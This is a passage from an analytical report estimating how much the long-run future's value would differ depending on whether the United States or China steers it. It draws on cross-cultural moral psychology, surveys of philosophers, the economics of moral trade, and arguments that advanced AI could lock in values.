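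A population might also allow reflection only within limits. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their goals, not whether the goals are wrong. Citizens could likewise ask a superintelligent adviser how best to serve their religion or nation. The advisers in both countries might agree about what an impartial person would want, but their agreement would have no effect if nobody asked them.

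People can reflect perfectly and still be self-interested or partial to their own country. More knowledge would not by itself lead an American or Chinese nationalist to give up that partiality.

Evaluators who appeal to reflection must still choose which values to judge by. An American could judge a China-steered future by their own present values or by the values they would hold after reflection. If those later values would seem alien to them now, the two judgments may differ more than the American and Chinese averages do today.

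### A disagreement about punishing an innocent man

In a familiar objection to utilitarianism, officials can prevent a deadly riot only by punishing someone they know to be innocent. The objection is strongest if every reasonable person thinks this would be wrong. In a 2008 chapter on moral disagreement, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias cited a study suggesting that not everyone thinks so, which compared Americans of mostly European descent with Chinese people living in China. According to the blog post *Eastern intuitions about framing* (2006), they used the study to question whether the intuition against framing the innocent extends beyond Western culture.

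Participants read about a town with a history of ethnic violence. An unidentified member of an ethnic minority has committed a murder, and the police chief and judge know townspeople will riot against the whole minority unless the authorities quickly punish someone. The officials convict and imprison an innocent member of the minority. This prevents the riot, along with many deaths and serious injuries. The Chinese participants were less likely than the Americans to say the officials had acted wrongly, and more likely to hold the potential rioters responsible for what happened to the innocent man.

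#### Would the disagreement survive full information?

People would usually argue about whether the man is innocent and whether imprisoning him prevented the riot, but the story settles both. This makes the disagreement a better candidate for a real difference in values than most survey gaps.

But readers may make different assumptions about whether the truth will come out, whether people will then stop trusting the courts, and whether the officials will find it easier to frame someone next time. Someone who expects all three has good reason to oppose the conviction, even if they care only about preventing harm. Researchers could test this explanation by asking participants what they expect to happen and comparing Americans and Chinese who expect the same things. If the gap disappeared, it would have come from different beliefs about the consequences.

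The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral psychology applies similar tests to a difference within the United States. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that white Southerners have a stronger culture of honor than Northerners, and so are more willing to excuse violent responses to insults. They sent employers letters from two invented job applicants. One had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée, and the other had stolen a car. In the 112 replies they assessed, Southern employers were more sympathetic than Northern ones to the killer but not to the thief.

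In a laboratory experiment, a stranger bumped into and insulted some of the male students, who were Southerners and Northerners. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85 percent in the insulted Southerners and about 35 percent in the insulted Northerners. It rose by about 40 percent in students from both groups who were not insulted.

The entry argues that better conditions might not remove this difference. Southerners sympathized with a stranger, so they do not seem to be making exceptions for themselves. Both groups can agree on what the man in the bar said and did, and there is no independent evidence that either group reasons badly. The entry acknowledges that these conclusions are tentative, and that Southerners might change their minds if they became vividly aware of how much violence their code causes.

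The magistrate case gives similar results on these tests. The participants had nothing to gain from the conviction, they all had the same central facts from the story, and neither answer is irrational on its face. A stricter test of impartiality would ask those who approved whether they would still approve if they were the innocent man, though a utilitarian could consistently say yes.

#### Replies to the study

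One reply is that a difference in average ratings may reflect how strongly people disapprove, not whether they do. The philosopher Ben Fraser and the psychologist Marc Hauser argued that Northerners and Southerners in the studies of honor may both condemn violence after an insult and differ only in how severely. If most Chinese participants in the magistrate study also thought the officials had acted wrongly, the two countries would differ in how strongly they disapproved, but a majority in each would forbid the conviction.

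Fraser and Hauser prefer the example of a study by Linda Abarbanell and Hauser, which found that rural Mayan people in Mexico did not judge harmful acts to be worse than failures to act that caused the same harm, while nearby urban Mayans and Western internet users did. This distinction is central to the magistrate case because officials who convict the man harm him by acting, while those who refuse only fail to stop a riot. The study shows that cultures can differ in the principles behind their judgments as well as in the judgments themselves, though it contains no evidence about China.

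The number of deaths it would take to change someone's mind also matters. Suppose a typical Chinese participant would accept the conviction if it saved at least 10 lives, and a typical American only if it saved at least 1,000. They would disagree about a riot that would kill 100 people but agree about one that would kill 1,000 or more. If the American would instead refuse however many people died, larger stakes would make the disagreement more important. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by asking participants about several different death tolls. Reflection might bring two finite limits together more easily than it could persuade someone to give up an absolute rule.

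An advanced civilization might have to decide whether to let a few minds suffer so that a great many could flourish. A population's view on framing an innocent man to prevent a riot is some evidence of what it would choose, even though such a civilization would seldom face that particular case. An evaluator who thinks such trade-offs are wrong would prefer the future of the population that refuses them, while one who adds up wellbeing might prefer the other. So even if the populations still disagreed after reflection, the sign of *D* would depend on the evaluator's values.

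### What trained reflection shows so far

Nobody has observed a population reflecting for centuries, but philosophers spend whole careers on moral questions and know each other's arguments. If reflection quickly made people's values converge, philosophers should agree more than they do.

In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed about 1,800 philosophers for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. Roughly a third of respondents accepted or leaned toward each of the three main families of moral theory: consequentialism, deontology (on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results) and virtue ethics (which starts from good character). If each philosopher favored only one, two chosen at random would agree about a third of the time, as often as if they had picked their theories by chance.

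Their answers to particular questions were less evenly divided. About 56 percent said that one should not push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people, and about 22 percent said one should. The footbridge case resembles the magistrate case, and a substantial minority still favors sacrificing the one person after hearing the arguments. About 77 percent said they would refuse to enter a machine that offered a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences, and about 13 percent said they would enter. Many people without philosophical training also refuse, so reflection may have preserved this agreement rather than created it.

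Derek Parfit thought it was too early to give up on convergence. He argued that secular moral reasoning has a short history and that religion held it back, much as it once held back science. Philosophers' training also leaves them far from fully informed, and people who enjoy disagreeing may be more likely to become philosophers. Given most of these considerations, we should expect disagreement now even if views converge later.

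The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral disagreement points out a more basic difficulty, which is that philosophers disagree about what good moral reflection consists of. Some regard emotion as a source of bias, for example, while others think it helps people notice what matters. The entry suggests that until philosophers agree on which influences count as distortions, any confident estimate of how much disagreement would survive ideal reflection may be premature.

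Long before he proposed cognitive psychotherapy, Brandt studied this question by living among the Hopi of Arizona and comparing their moral attitudes with those of white Americans. In a 1954 book, he reported basic differences, including in how much animal suffering mattered, that he could not trace to different factual beliefs. Later writers have challenged his conclusion. But if he was right, correcting mistakes would not always make two cultures' values converge, even on animal suffering, a subject close to the treatment of digital minds.

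The PhilPapers results show that trained philosophers remain divided, but most respondents worked in English-speaking countries, so the survey can't show whether nationality influences the views people reach on reflection. A better test would compare American and Chinese philosophers who had studied the same arguments. If each theory were accepted by the same proportion in both countries, that would support the view that reflection leads both populations to the same distribution of values, even if philosophers within each country still disagreed. If the two groups still differed by about as much as their compatriots do, the survey gap would look more like a lasting difference in values.

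## Whether compromise and trade would make up the loss

Real populations contain many moral views, although a formal model can treat a population as a single chooser that picks its favorite future. The United States and China each have utilitarians, religious believers, nationalists, environmentalists and a great many people who mainly want a good life for their families. The two countries may differ only in how many people hold each view. If these groups divide the future among themselves, or bargain over it, people whose view would lose every vote may still get much of what they want.

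MacAskill and Assadi give this possible division of resources as one reason to expect that the future's value could be middling.

### Shares without trade

Suppose an evaluator thinks value grows in proportion to resources, and only one use of them, such as creating a particular kind of happy digital mind, has any value. Suppose also that 2 percent of Americans and 1 percent of Chinese people share this view (both figures are invented). If every citizen controls an equal share of the resources and nobody trades, the evaluator scores the US-steered future at 0.02 and the China-steered future at 0.01.

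The difference, *D*, is only 0.01. Nearly all of the loss comes from the 98 or 99 percent of people in each country who want something else. Replacing the Chinese population with the American one would recover about a hundredth of that loss.

If each population decided everything by majority vote, both futures would score 0. An evaluator with limited wants might do well in either country without any trade if 1 percent of the resources were enough to satisfy those wants.

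### How people with different morals can trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In one of its examples, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

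People who want opposite things can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the two gifts would roughly cancel out, both prefer to give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side campaigns twice as effectively as the other. Each then thinks the two gifts together would help their own side as much as a $500 gift to it alone, so they should agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign. Two populations with opposite aims could likewise stop spending resources on undoing each other's work.

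Forethought expects that the far future could offer enormous gains from compromise and trade. For example, most people might want a happy, free, familiar society, while a minority of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, even if the utilitarians were a very small minority. Similarly, a rich collector who cares more than anyone else about Roman coins showing Julius Caesar can buy most of them while owning a tiny part of the world's wealth.

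Groups gain most from trade when they want different things. Some may want planets suitable for life, while others want particularly beautiful regions of space. Some may care about our own solar system, or about getting resources soon, while others don't mind where their resources are or how long they wait. Groups may also differ in how much risk they will accept, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

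Two groups with different values can sometimes both benefit from the same resources. If one values only bliss and the other mainly values wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. Forethought calls this a "hybrid good". It may give each group almost as much of what it values as controlling everything would.

### What trade does to the gap

Suppose, in the earlier example, that other groups can adapt their projects to achieve 90 percent of what the evaluator would have achieved with the same resources, while giving up almost nothing themselves. The US-steered future then scores 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.9, or 0.902, and the China-steered future scores 0.901. Both futures are far better than before, and the gap between them has nearly vanished. This could happen if most people cared little about digital minds but could treat them well very cheaply, because the minority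 who did care could pay them to do so.

The result depends heavily on how much adapting a project reduces the value the other groups would have got from its resources. The table shows how the scores change with the percentage lost, assuming the minority has to compensate the other groups for the loss out of its own share.

| Cost to other groups of adapting a project | US-steered future | China-steered future | *D* |
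|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.001 |
| 2% | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 90% or more (no trade) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At a cost of 1 percent, even the smaller minority has enough resources to get every project adapted. At 2 percent, only the larger one does, and *D* is more than 40 times as large as it would have been without trade. Trade lets both minorities get more from their resources, so it widens the gap between them until the smaller one can also get everything it wants. The table assumes that other groups charge only enough to cover their costs. If they bargained harder, both minorities would get less.

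Another position Moorhouse describes in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* is that other people would give up little that they value by accommodating a person's aims, and that person would give up little by accommodating theirs. Such a person could expect to secure a great future through trade, though Moorhouse warns that the position may be harder to defend than it first appears.

### Views that compete for the same resources

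Trade helps less when several groups want as many resources as possible and don't mind when they get them. If each group also has a very particular best use for those resources, no compromise is likely to give any group much more than it would get from its own share. Forethought adds that superficially similar views can have the least to gain from trading with each other. For example, Annie and Bob might both value worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can each probably strike a better bargain with Claudia than with each other, since they agree that nobody can worship both gods at once. Nationalists in two countries might be in the same position.

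People who want ever more resources can still gain by trading with people whose wants are limited, who may give up distant galaxies for little in return. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists' share of the people whose wants grow in proportion to resources will be about ten times their share of the whole population. If the same multiple applied to supporters of the evaluator's view, and people with limited wants gave up their claims for little in return, those supporters would end up with about 20 percent of the resources in the US-steered future and 10 percent in the China-steered one. *D* would then rise from 0.01 to 0.1. The multiple could be much smaller if wealth and reflection led many more people to want resources without limit, and it would fall to one if everyone did.

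#### Goods that many people value a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a kind of trade that could work even among people whose wants have no limit. In its example, each person values simulated copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a good that everyone values. Acting alone, each person spends everything on copies of themselves. If a million people instead agree to spend everything on the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as they could have bought alone, so each is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

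*The value of moral diversity* represents such preferences with the formula

*u*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *m* × *y*,

where *x*ᵢ is what person *i* spends on private aims, *y* is what everyone together spends on the shared good, and *m* is how much person *i* values a unit of spending on the shared good compared with a unit on their private aims. If *n* people with equal resources *w* each pursue their private aims, each gets *w*. If they pool everything, each gets *m* × *n* × *w*. Pooling is therefore better for everyone whenever *m* × *n* is greater than 1. In the example of simulated copies, *m* is one-thousandth and *n* is a million.

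People still need a way to enforce the agreement, because each would do better by keeping their own resources while everyone else contributed. If they can enforce it, the effect on *D* depends on what people in each country have in common. If Americans and Chinese people would fund the same goods, such as healthy and happy lives, both futures would improve and *D* might stay small. But if most Americans value a different good from the one most Chinese people value, pooling could increase *D* by replacing two similar mixtures of private projects with two very different national projects.

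### What could prevent trade

#### Concentrated power

A group can't bargain if none of its members has any power. If ten randomly chosen citizens came to control everything in each country, the chance that at least one held the evaluator's view would be about 18 percent in the United States and 10 percent in China. With a thousand powerholders, it would be well over 99 percent in both. Concentrating power also makes it harder to fund shared goods, since ten people would gain from pooling their resources only if each valued the shared good at least a tenth as much as their private aims.

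#### Bans and refusals

A majority can forbid something that it doesn't value, even if a minority values it highly. MacAskill gives the example of rich countries that ban the distribution of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a minority values and which arguably do little social harm. Whether the majority tolerates projects it dislikes could matter more to a minority than the difference between 2 and 1 percent. If one population allowed such projects and asked for little in return for its cooperation, while the other banned them, the evaluator might score the first future at 0.9 and the second at 0. Questions about what people would tolerate may therefore be more useful for estimating *D* than questions about how they want to live.

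People may also refuse a trade that they think would improve the world. For example, someone can believe that carbon offsets reduce the harm from climate change and still think it wrong to buy them.

#### Distrust

Ord says moral trade requires two kinds of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat, and that he wouldn't have stopped without the deal. Receipts, inspections and deposits forfeited for cheating can help with the first problem. Forethought thinks superintelligent AI could make contracts practically unbreakable, which might solve it. But a contract can't prove what someone would have done without it, and Ord thinks this second problem could prevent many of the possible gains from trade.

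The prospect of payment may also encourage bad behavior. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop, and if opponents of eternal punishment paid its supporters to give it up, more people might claim to support it. Ord doubts that such incentives would make trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers they thought made things worse.

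#### Timing

Two countries might have to reach an agreement before either knows which will come out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future in which nobody makes such agreements before AI rapidly accelerates its own development. By the time one major power pulls ahead, it is too late to negotiate, and the losers get nothing.

Suppose the US and China each have a 50 percent chance of steering the future. An American evaluator with limited wants would score a US-steered future at 1 and a China-steered one at 0.3, for an average of 0.65. If the countries agree early that the winner will give the loser 1 percent of the resources, and this is enough to raise the losing future to 0.9 while barely affecting the winning one, the average rises to about 0.95 and *D* falls from 0.7 to about 0.1. The deal doesn't change the average score of an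 evaluator whose wants have no limit and who values only what their own side controls, because that person expects half of the resources either way.

The drawback of early deals is that people make them before they have had much time to reflect. But waiting can make bargaining harder, because people who have grown very rich may care mainly about the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, which a small share of the resources can't satisfy.

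#### Threats

Bargaining also makes extortion possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources. Bob may then think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

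The harm from threats depends on how the evaluator weighs bad outcomes against good ones. In an example from MacAskill, people spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. If good and bad count equally, the future loses at most 2 percentage points of value, one from the good those resources no longer produce and one from the bad they produce instead. If bad counts 100 times as much as good, the future's total value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

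Laws against blackmail and coercion might help, but existing laws permit some destructive threats, and it may be hard to define which ones to ban. An evaluator who gives great weight to suffering would want to know how readily each population would carry out a threat that also harmed itself. The small regional difference in willingness to punish unfairness, described earlier, is weak evidence of this, because punishing someone for unfair treatment is quite different from extorting them.

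### When rare aims carry most of the value

The case for trade is weaker if nearly all of the possible value comes from aims that hardly anyone holds. Suppose an evaluator thinks that one use of resources is a million times as good as any other. One American in a million wants that use, and nobody in China does. If everyone uses an equal share of resources as they like, the China-steered future scores 0.000001 out of a possible 1. The US-steered future scores about twice as much, because those few Americans contribute as much value as all the others combined.

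The difference in scores is still only about a millionth. If trade were very easy, though, the few Americans with the rare aim might persuade everyone else to adapt their projects, which would raise the score of the US-steered future to 0.9. Nobody in China would ask for this, so the China-steered future would stay at 0.000001. With trade, the value of the future can therefore depend heavily on whether a view has any supporters at all. An ordinary survey is very unlikely to detect them, since only about one in a thousand random samples of 1,000 people would include someone from a one-in-a-million group.

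Such a complete difference between two large countries seems unlikely, though. If one person in a million held the view regardless of nationality, the United States would have several hundred supporters and China more than a thousand. A country would probably have none only if the view depended on something specific to the other country's culture. But supporters this rare might have too few resources to buy much. Even if adapting a project cost just 1 percent of its budget, they could pay to adapt only one ten-thousandth of everyone else's projects.

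### Evaluators with no share of power

All of these bargains require someone to represent the evaluator's values. Carlsmith asks whether a future with many powerful groups would be better than one with a single ruler, even for a person whose values no one in power shares. He thinks many people intuitively believe it would, but he knows of no strong argument for that view.

Carlsmith says that exact agreement with the person's values might be unlikely even among many groups, and that appealing to the chance that at least one group shares them changes the question. If value is fragile, a group with nearly the right values would be little help. One AI might fill its part of the universe with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, and the whole would be no better than a universe of paperclips. The groups might also bargain their way to a single combined set of goals and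 then act like one ruler.

Carlsmith considers two more hopeful possibilities. Competition might stop any group from pushing its aims to the extreme, where values diverge most. But he can't think of a convincing example, and a group with limited options can still search for the best of them. Groups that must constantly deal with one another might also create something healthier than separate private empires. Carlsmith thinks this deserves more study, but doesn't see why the result would be better by the standards of someone who had no part in it.

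Dividing resources among many groups can help an evaluator whose wants are limited. Suppose each group, despite having different values from the evaluator, has an independent 10 percent chance of creating something the evaluator would love. A single ruler gives the evaluator a 10 percent chance of success. With 100 equal groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent, so an evaluator who needs only 1 percent of the resources used well is almost certain to be satisfied. If the value to the evaluator instead grows in proportion to the resources used well, the average outcome is 10 percent of the maximum in both cases, and having many groups only makes the result more predictable.

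This argument fails if value is so fragile that each group's chance of success is close to zero. It also works in reverse for anyone who thinks a little torment would ruin the whole future. If each group had a 1 percent chance of creating a place of torment, 100 independent groups would have about a 63 percent chance of creating at least one.

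## How long a gap lasts, and a worked estimate for the United States and China

A difference in values affects the far future only if it still exists at lock-in. Suppose each generation keeps 80 percent of the gap it inherits. After ten generations, about 11 percent of the original gap remains (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If a generation is 25 years, a gap of 0.5 standard deviations today would shrink to 0.4 by the early 2050s and to about 0.05 by the 2270s.

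The 80 percent is invented, and the table shows how much depends on it.

| Share of the gap that each generation keeps | Left after 25 years | Left after 100 years | Left after 250 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 41% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 60% |
| 105% | 105% | 122% | 163% |

The highest and lowest rates give estimates that differ by a factor of about two if lock-in comes within a generation, and by a factor of more than 1,600 if it comes after 250 years.

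A gap may also shrink for a while and then stop. If two populations start 0.5 apart but are heading for averages 0.3 apart, and the excess over 0.3 shrinks by a fifth each generation, the gap will still be about 0.32 after ten generations. *BOSS blog 1*, a post on Geert Hofstede's website, quotes Sjoerd Beugelsdijk and Chris Welzel (2018), who found that countries' cultural positions relative to one another are stable. They trace about half of the variation between countries to lasting differences with roots in the distant past. But countries can keep the same order while the gaps between them shrink or grow.

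### Whether national values are growing apart

Many gaps have grown over the last four decades. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analyzed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers to 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the country averages spread in each of the survey's seven rounds. The spread tended to grow for 27 of the questions. It grew most on questions about individual freedom, including by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience.

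Some countries moved in opposite directions. Between the first survey in each country and the most recent one, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

Other places moved in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, also describes how values that favor individual freedom over obedience rose almost everywhere, but fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones.

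The average divergence is small, though. On the 0-to-1 scale, a typical country's distance from the global median grew by about 0.003 per round, or less than 0.02 over the whole period. The divergence has also slowed. In a fixed group of 33 countries, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s.

*Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* used the same survey to compare 18 countries in 1995–1998 and 2010–2014, and reached a more mixed conclusion. It found a general shift toward the traits of rich, individualist Western countries, and convergence in the qualities that parents want their children to have. Whether values seem to be converging therefore depends partly on which countries, years and questions researchers choose.

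It is hard to apply any of this to one pair of countries. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with similar incomes tend to have similar values, which suggests that Chinese values might move toward American ones as China grows richer. But they also found that values have become more alike among neighboring countries and less alike between regions. Wealthier countries tended to have more unusual values in Europe, but they found no such link in Asia.

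They also name China as a country whose people have come to agree with one another on values that differ from those elsewhere. Growing agreement within a country raises *d* even if the averages don't change. For example, a gap of 0.1 on the survey's scale is 0.4 standard deviations when individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, and 0.5 when that falls to 0.2.

The seven questions that diverged most concern sex, divorce, abortion, obedience and choosing to die. An advanced civilization might not face most of these issues in their present form. But the questions also measure how willing people are to let others live in ways they dislike, and a minority's chance of pursuing its own projects may depend on that willingness. If tolerance keeps diverging, trade could recover much more of the loss in one population's future than in the other's. Jackson and Medvedev caution that their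 results may be peculiar to the decades around the end of the Cold War.

### How lock-in could happen

Values have kept changing partly because people die, children disagree with their parents, and rivals overthrow rulers. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced technology could remove all of these causes.

The essay uses the definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterward. Values could still change after lock-in, as long as they stayed within a much narrower range.

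MacAskill summarizes their argument with the example of a country that dominates the world after people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and wants to preserve a constitution forever. It could:

1. build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it;
2. give that AGI authority over all military and police AIs and robots;
3. store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all;
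4. reload the original from time to time to check that later versions have kept its goals.

He compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's AIs would enforce.

Other technologies could let close to 100 percent of a gap pass from each generation to the next. Rulers might live indefinitely, and societies might choose the preferences of their children and of the digital minds they create. People might edit their own minds so that no evidence could weaken their faith or their loyalty to a party. Once there was little left to invent, new technology would no longer upset the existing order. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the groups that settle them first could keep them.

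MacAskill thinks all this could begin soon. In August 2025 he cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77 percent. That is less than one generation away, so if AGI arrived by then and locked in values, and each generation kept 80 percent of the gap, more than 80 percent of today's gap would remain.

Early lock-in also makes it harder to assume that citizens' values determine the future. MacAskill expects rapid AI progress to concentrate power, and thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are unusually prone to sadism and narcissism.

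Even if rulers deferred to their citizens, the AIs enforcing the citizens' values would have to represent those values accurately. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two values questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American language models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. It concluded that American values persist in the Chinese models. If a Chinese institution relied on such models without correcting them, the gap could shrink even if nobody in China changed their mind.

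### Objections to lock-in

MacAskill argues that past change does not show that change will continue, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. He is responding to the common objection that the effects of anything people do now will eventually disappear, which history seems to support because few past regimes or moral codes have lasted.

Even a small, constant risk of collapse would eventually end any regime. A contributor to a Forum discussion about the two countries points out that a system with a 99 percent chance of surviving each period has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 459 periods. If each period lasts ten years, that is about 4,600 years, which is short compared with the futures this report considers.

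Forethought describes a way around this problem called "lock-in escape velocity". A government secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. If the periods keep doubling, 30 of them add up to more than ten billion years. With a 1 percent risk of failure in each, the government would have a 74 percent chance of surviving them all. Its survival therefore depends on whether it can keep making itself more secure, which no government has yet done for long.

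Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is incomplete. *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the argument in a series of essays about the importance of this century. The writer calls his own main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that even a power that dominated Earth's civilization would face competition from aliens in about a billion years, so its values might not last forever. This hardly affects the comparison between the United States and China for an evaluator with limited wants, who could be satisfied many times over in a billion years. It matters more to an evaluator who thinks value keeps growing with time and resources.

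MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by only about a third by the end of this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

MacAskill also challenges people who think that the quality of a surviving civilization is impossible to predict. Many of them want to prevent an AI takeover, although an AI that replaced humanity would probably build a lasting civilization. To call a takeover bad for the long run, they must judge that civilization to be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason to allow that judgment but rule out any judgment about whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

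### Combining the steps

A rough estimate of the size of *D*, the difference in value between the two futures, multiplies four numbers:

size of *D* ≈ *L* × *P* × *R* × *T*.

*L* is the loss to the evaluator if today's gap stayed fixed and the other population strongly optimized the future for its own values. *P* is the share of that loss that persists until lock-in, *R* is the share that survives reflection, and *T* is the share that trade does not recover. MacAskill similarly multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future if humanity survives.

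| Case | *L* | *P* | *R* | *T* | Size of *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Large | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates from data. No survey or experiment has measured any of the four quantities for the United States and China.

In the small case, the two populations want the same goods but weight them slightly differently, and the evaluator adds the goods together. Lock-in is about three generations away, and reflection and trade each remove four-fifths of the remaining loss. In the middle case, lock-in comes after one generation, and reflection and trade each remove half of the remaining loss. In the large case, lock-in comes almost immediately, before people have had much chance to reflect or bargain.

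The large case, in which *L* is 0.9, also requires the evaluator to score their own population's future at 0.9 or more, unless the other population's future is worse than extinction. Someone who thinks their compatriots would also get many things wrong cannot lose that much from the choice of country. For such a person, *D* never rose above about 0.25 in the earlier model that multiplies many factors.

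Suppose an American scores a US-steered future at 0.9. They should accept an extinction risk of up to about 0.1 percent to have the United States steer the future in the small case, 7 percent in the middle case and 81 percent in the large case.

These limits assume that nothing valuable would replace humanity. MacAskill thinks another species would probably rebuild civilization if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle the region. Someone who expects such replacements to be as good as a human civilization might think that preventing extinction is worth 75 percent less than it first seems. The limit in the middle case would then rise from 7 to 27 percent.

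#### Which number matters most

The next table starts from the middle case, where the size of *D* is 0.06, and changes one number at a time to its value in the small or large case.

| Number changed | Result with its small-case value | Result with its large-case value |
|---|---|---|
| *L*, the loss from today's gap | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| *P*, the share that persists | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| *R*, the share that survives reflection | 0.02 | 0.11 |
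| *T*, the share that trade does not recover | 0.02 | 0.11 |

*L* has the largest effect. It depends on how hard the population optimizes and on how the evaluator judges the result, and a more precise survey would not determine either. Persistence, *P*, has the smallest effect, but only because it never falls below 0.5 here. If lock-in were ten generations away and each generation kept 80 percent of the loss, *P* would be 0.11 and the result would fall to 0.008.

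#### What multiplication leaves out

The four numbers probably depend on one another. Early lock-in would preserve today's gap and leave little time for reflection or negotiating trades. Suppose *L* is 0.3 and two scenarios are equally likely. With early lock-in, *P* is 1 and both *R* and *T* are 0.9. With late lock-in, *P* is 0.6 and both *R* and *T* are 0.1. The averages of *P*, *R* and *T* match the middle case, but the expected size of *D* is 0.12 instead of 0.06, with nearly all of it coming from the early scenario.

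The loss does not always shrink in proportion to the gap. In the earlier example of two goods on a curved frontier, halving a small difference in weights cuts the loss to about a quarter. Under majority voting, the loss may stay the same until the gap is small enough to change the result of the vote, and then vanish. The formula therefore has to use shares of the loss, not of the survey gap.

*P*, *R* and *T* can also be greater than 1. Values may diverge before lock-in, separate deliberation in each country may push the two populations further apart, and trade may help a larger minority much more than a smaller one.

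The formula gives the size of *D* but not its sign, which depends on the evaluator. If an impartial evaluator were 60 percent confident that the US-steered future was better, and put the size of the difference at 0.06 either way, the expected *D* would be only 0.6 × 0.06 − 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.012.

### Published comparisons of the two countries

Most published comparisons of American-led and Chinese-led futures depend mainly on governments and accidents, so their conclusions are weaker evidence about *D* than they may seem.

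#### The essay on a CCP-dominated future

The essay on a CCP-dominated future concludes that an American lead in AI would be better. It assumes that the leading country might gain lasting control of the future and that power in China would stay with a few leaders.

Some of its reasoning favors the CCP. The author suggests that a government with no fear of losing power might repress its people less, though he admits that secure authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control. He also thinks that superintelligent AI could help a planned economy avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward.

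His main worry is that moral progress would slow down. He thinks most moral innovation in recent centuries came from the West, and that open, pluralistic societies are better at taking strange new ideas seriously. He also expects less work on preventing an AI takeover if China leads, partly because its lead would probably be small and both countries would be racing.

This verdict depends little on what Chinese citizens value. The clearest exceptions are charitable giving and concern for animals. His point about Taiwan suggests he would worry much less about a future that ordinary Chinese people shaped through democratic institutions.

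One critic in the comments is torn and may slightly prefer a CCP-dominated future. He argues that belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West. A researcher replied with the survey on eternal punishment, which is weak evidence of the opposite. The critic also raises an objection about institutions, doubting that Western pluralism would survive advanced AI. If an economy works best when all its AIs share the same values, competition could remove the diversity that the essay hopes to protect.

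#### The challenge to the usual assumption

*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* is a post by a citizen of neither the United States nor China. It assumes that whichever government gets AGI first will be able to align it with the national interest, and asks why an outsider should prefer the American government.

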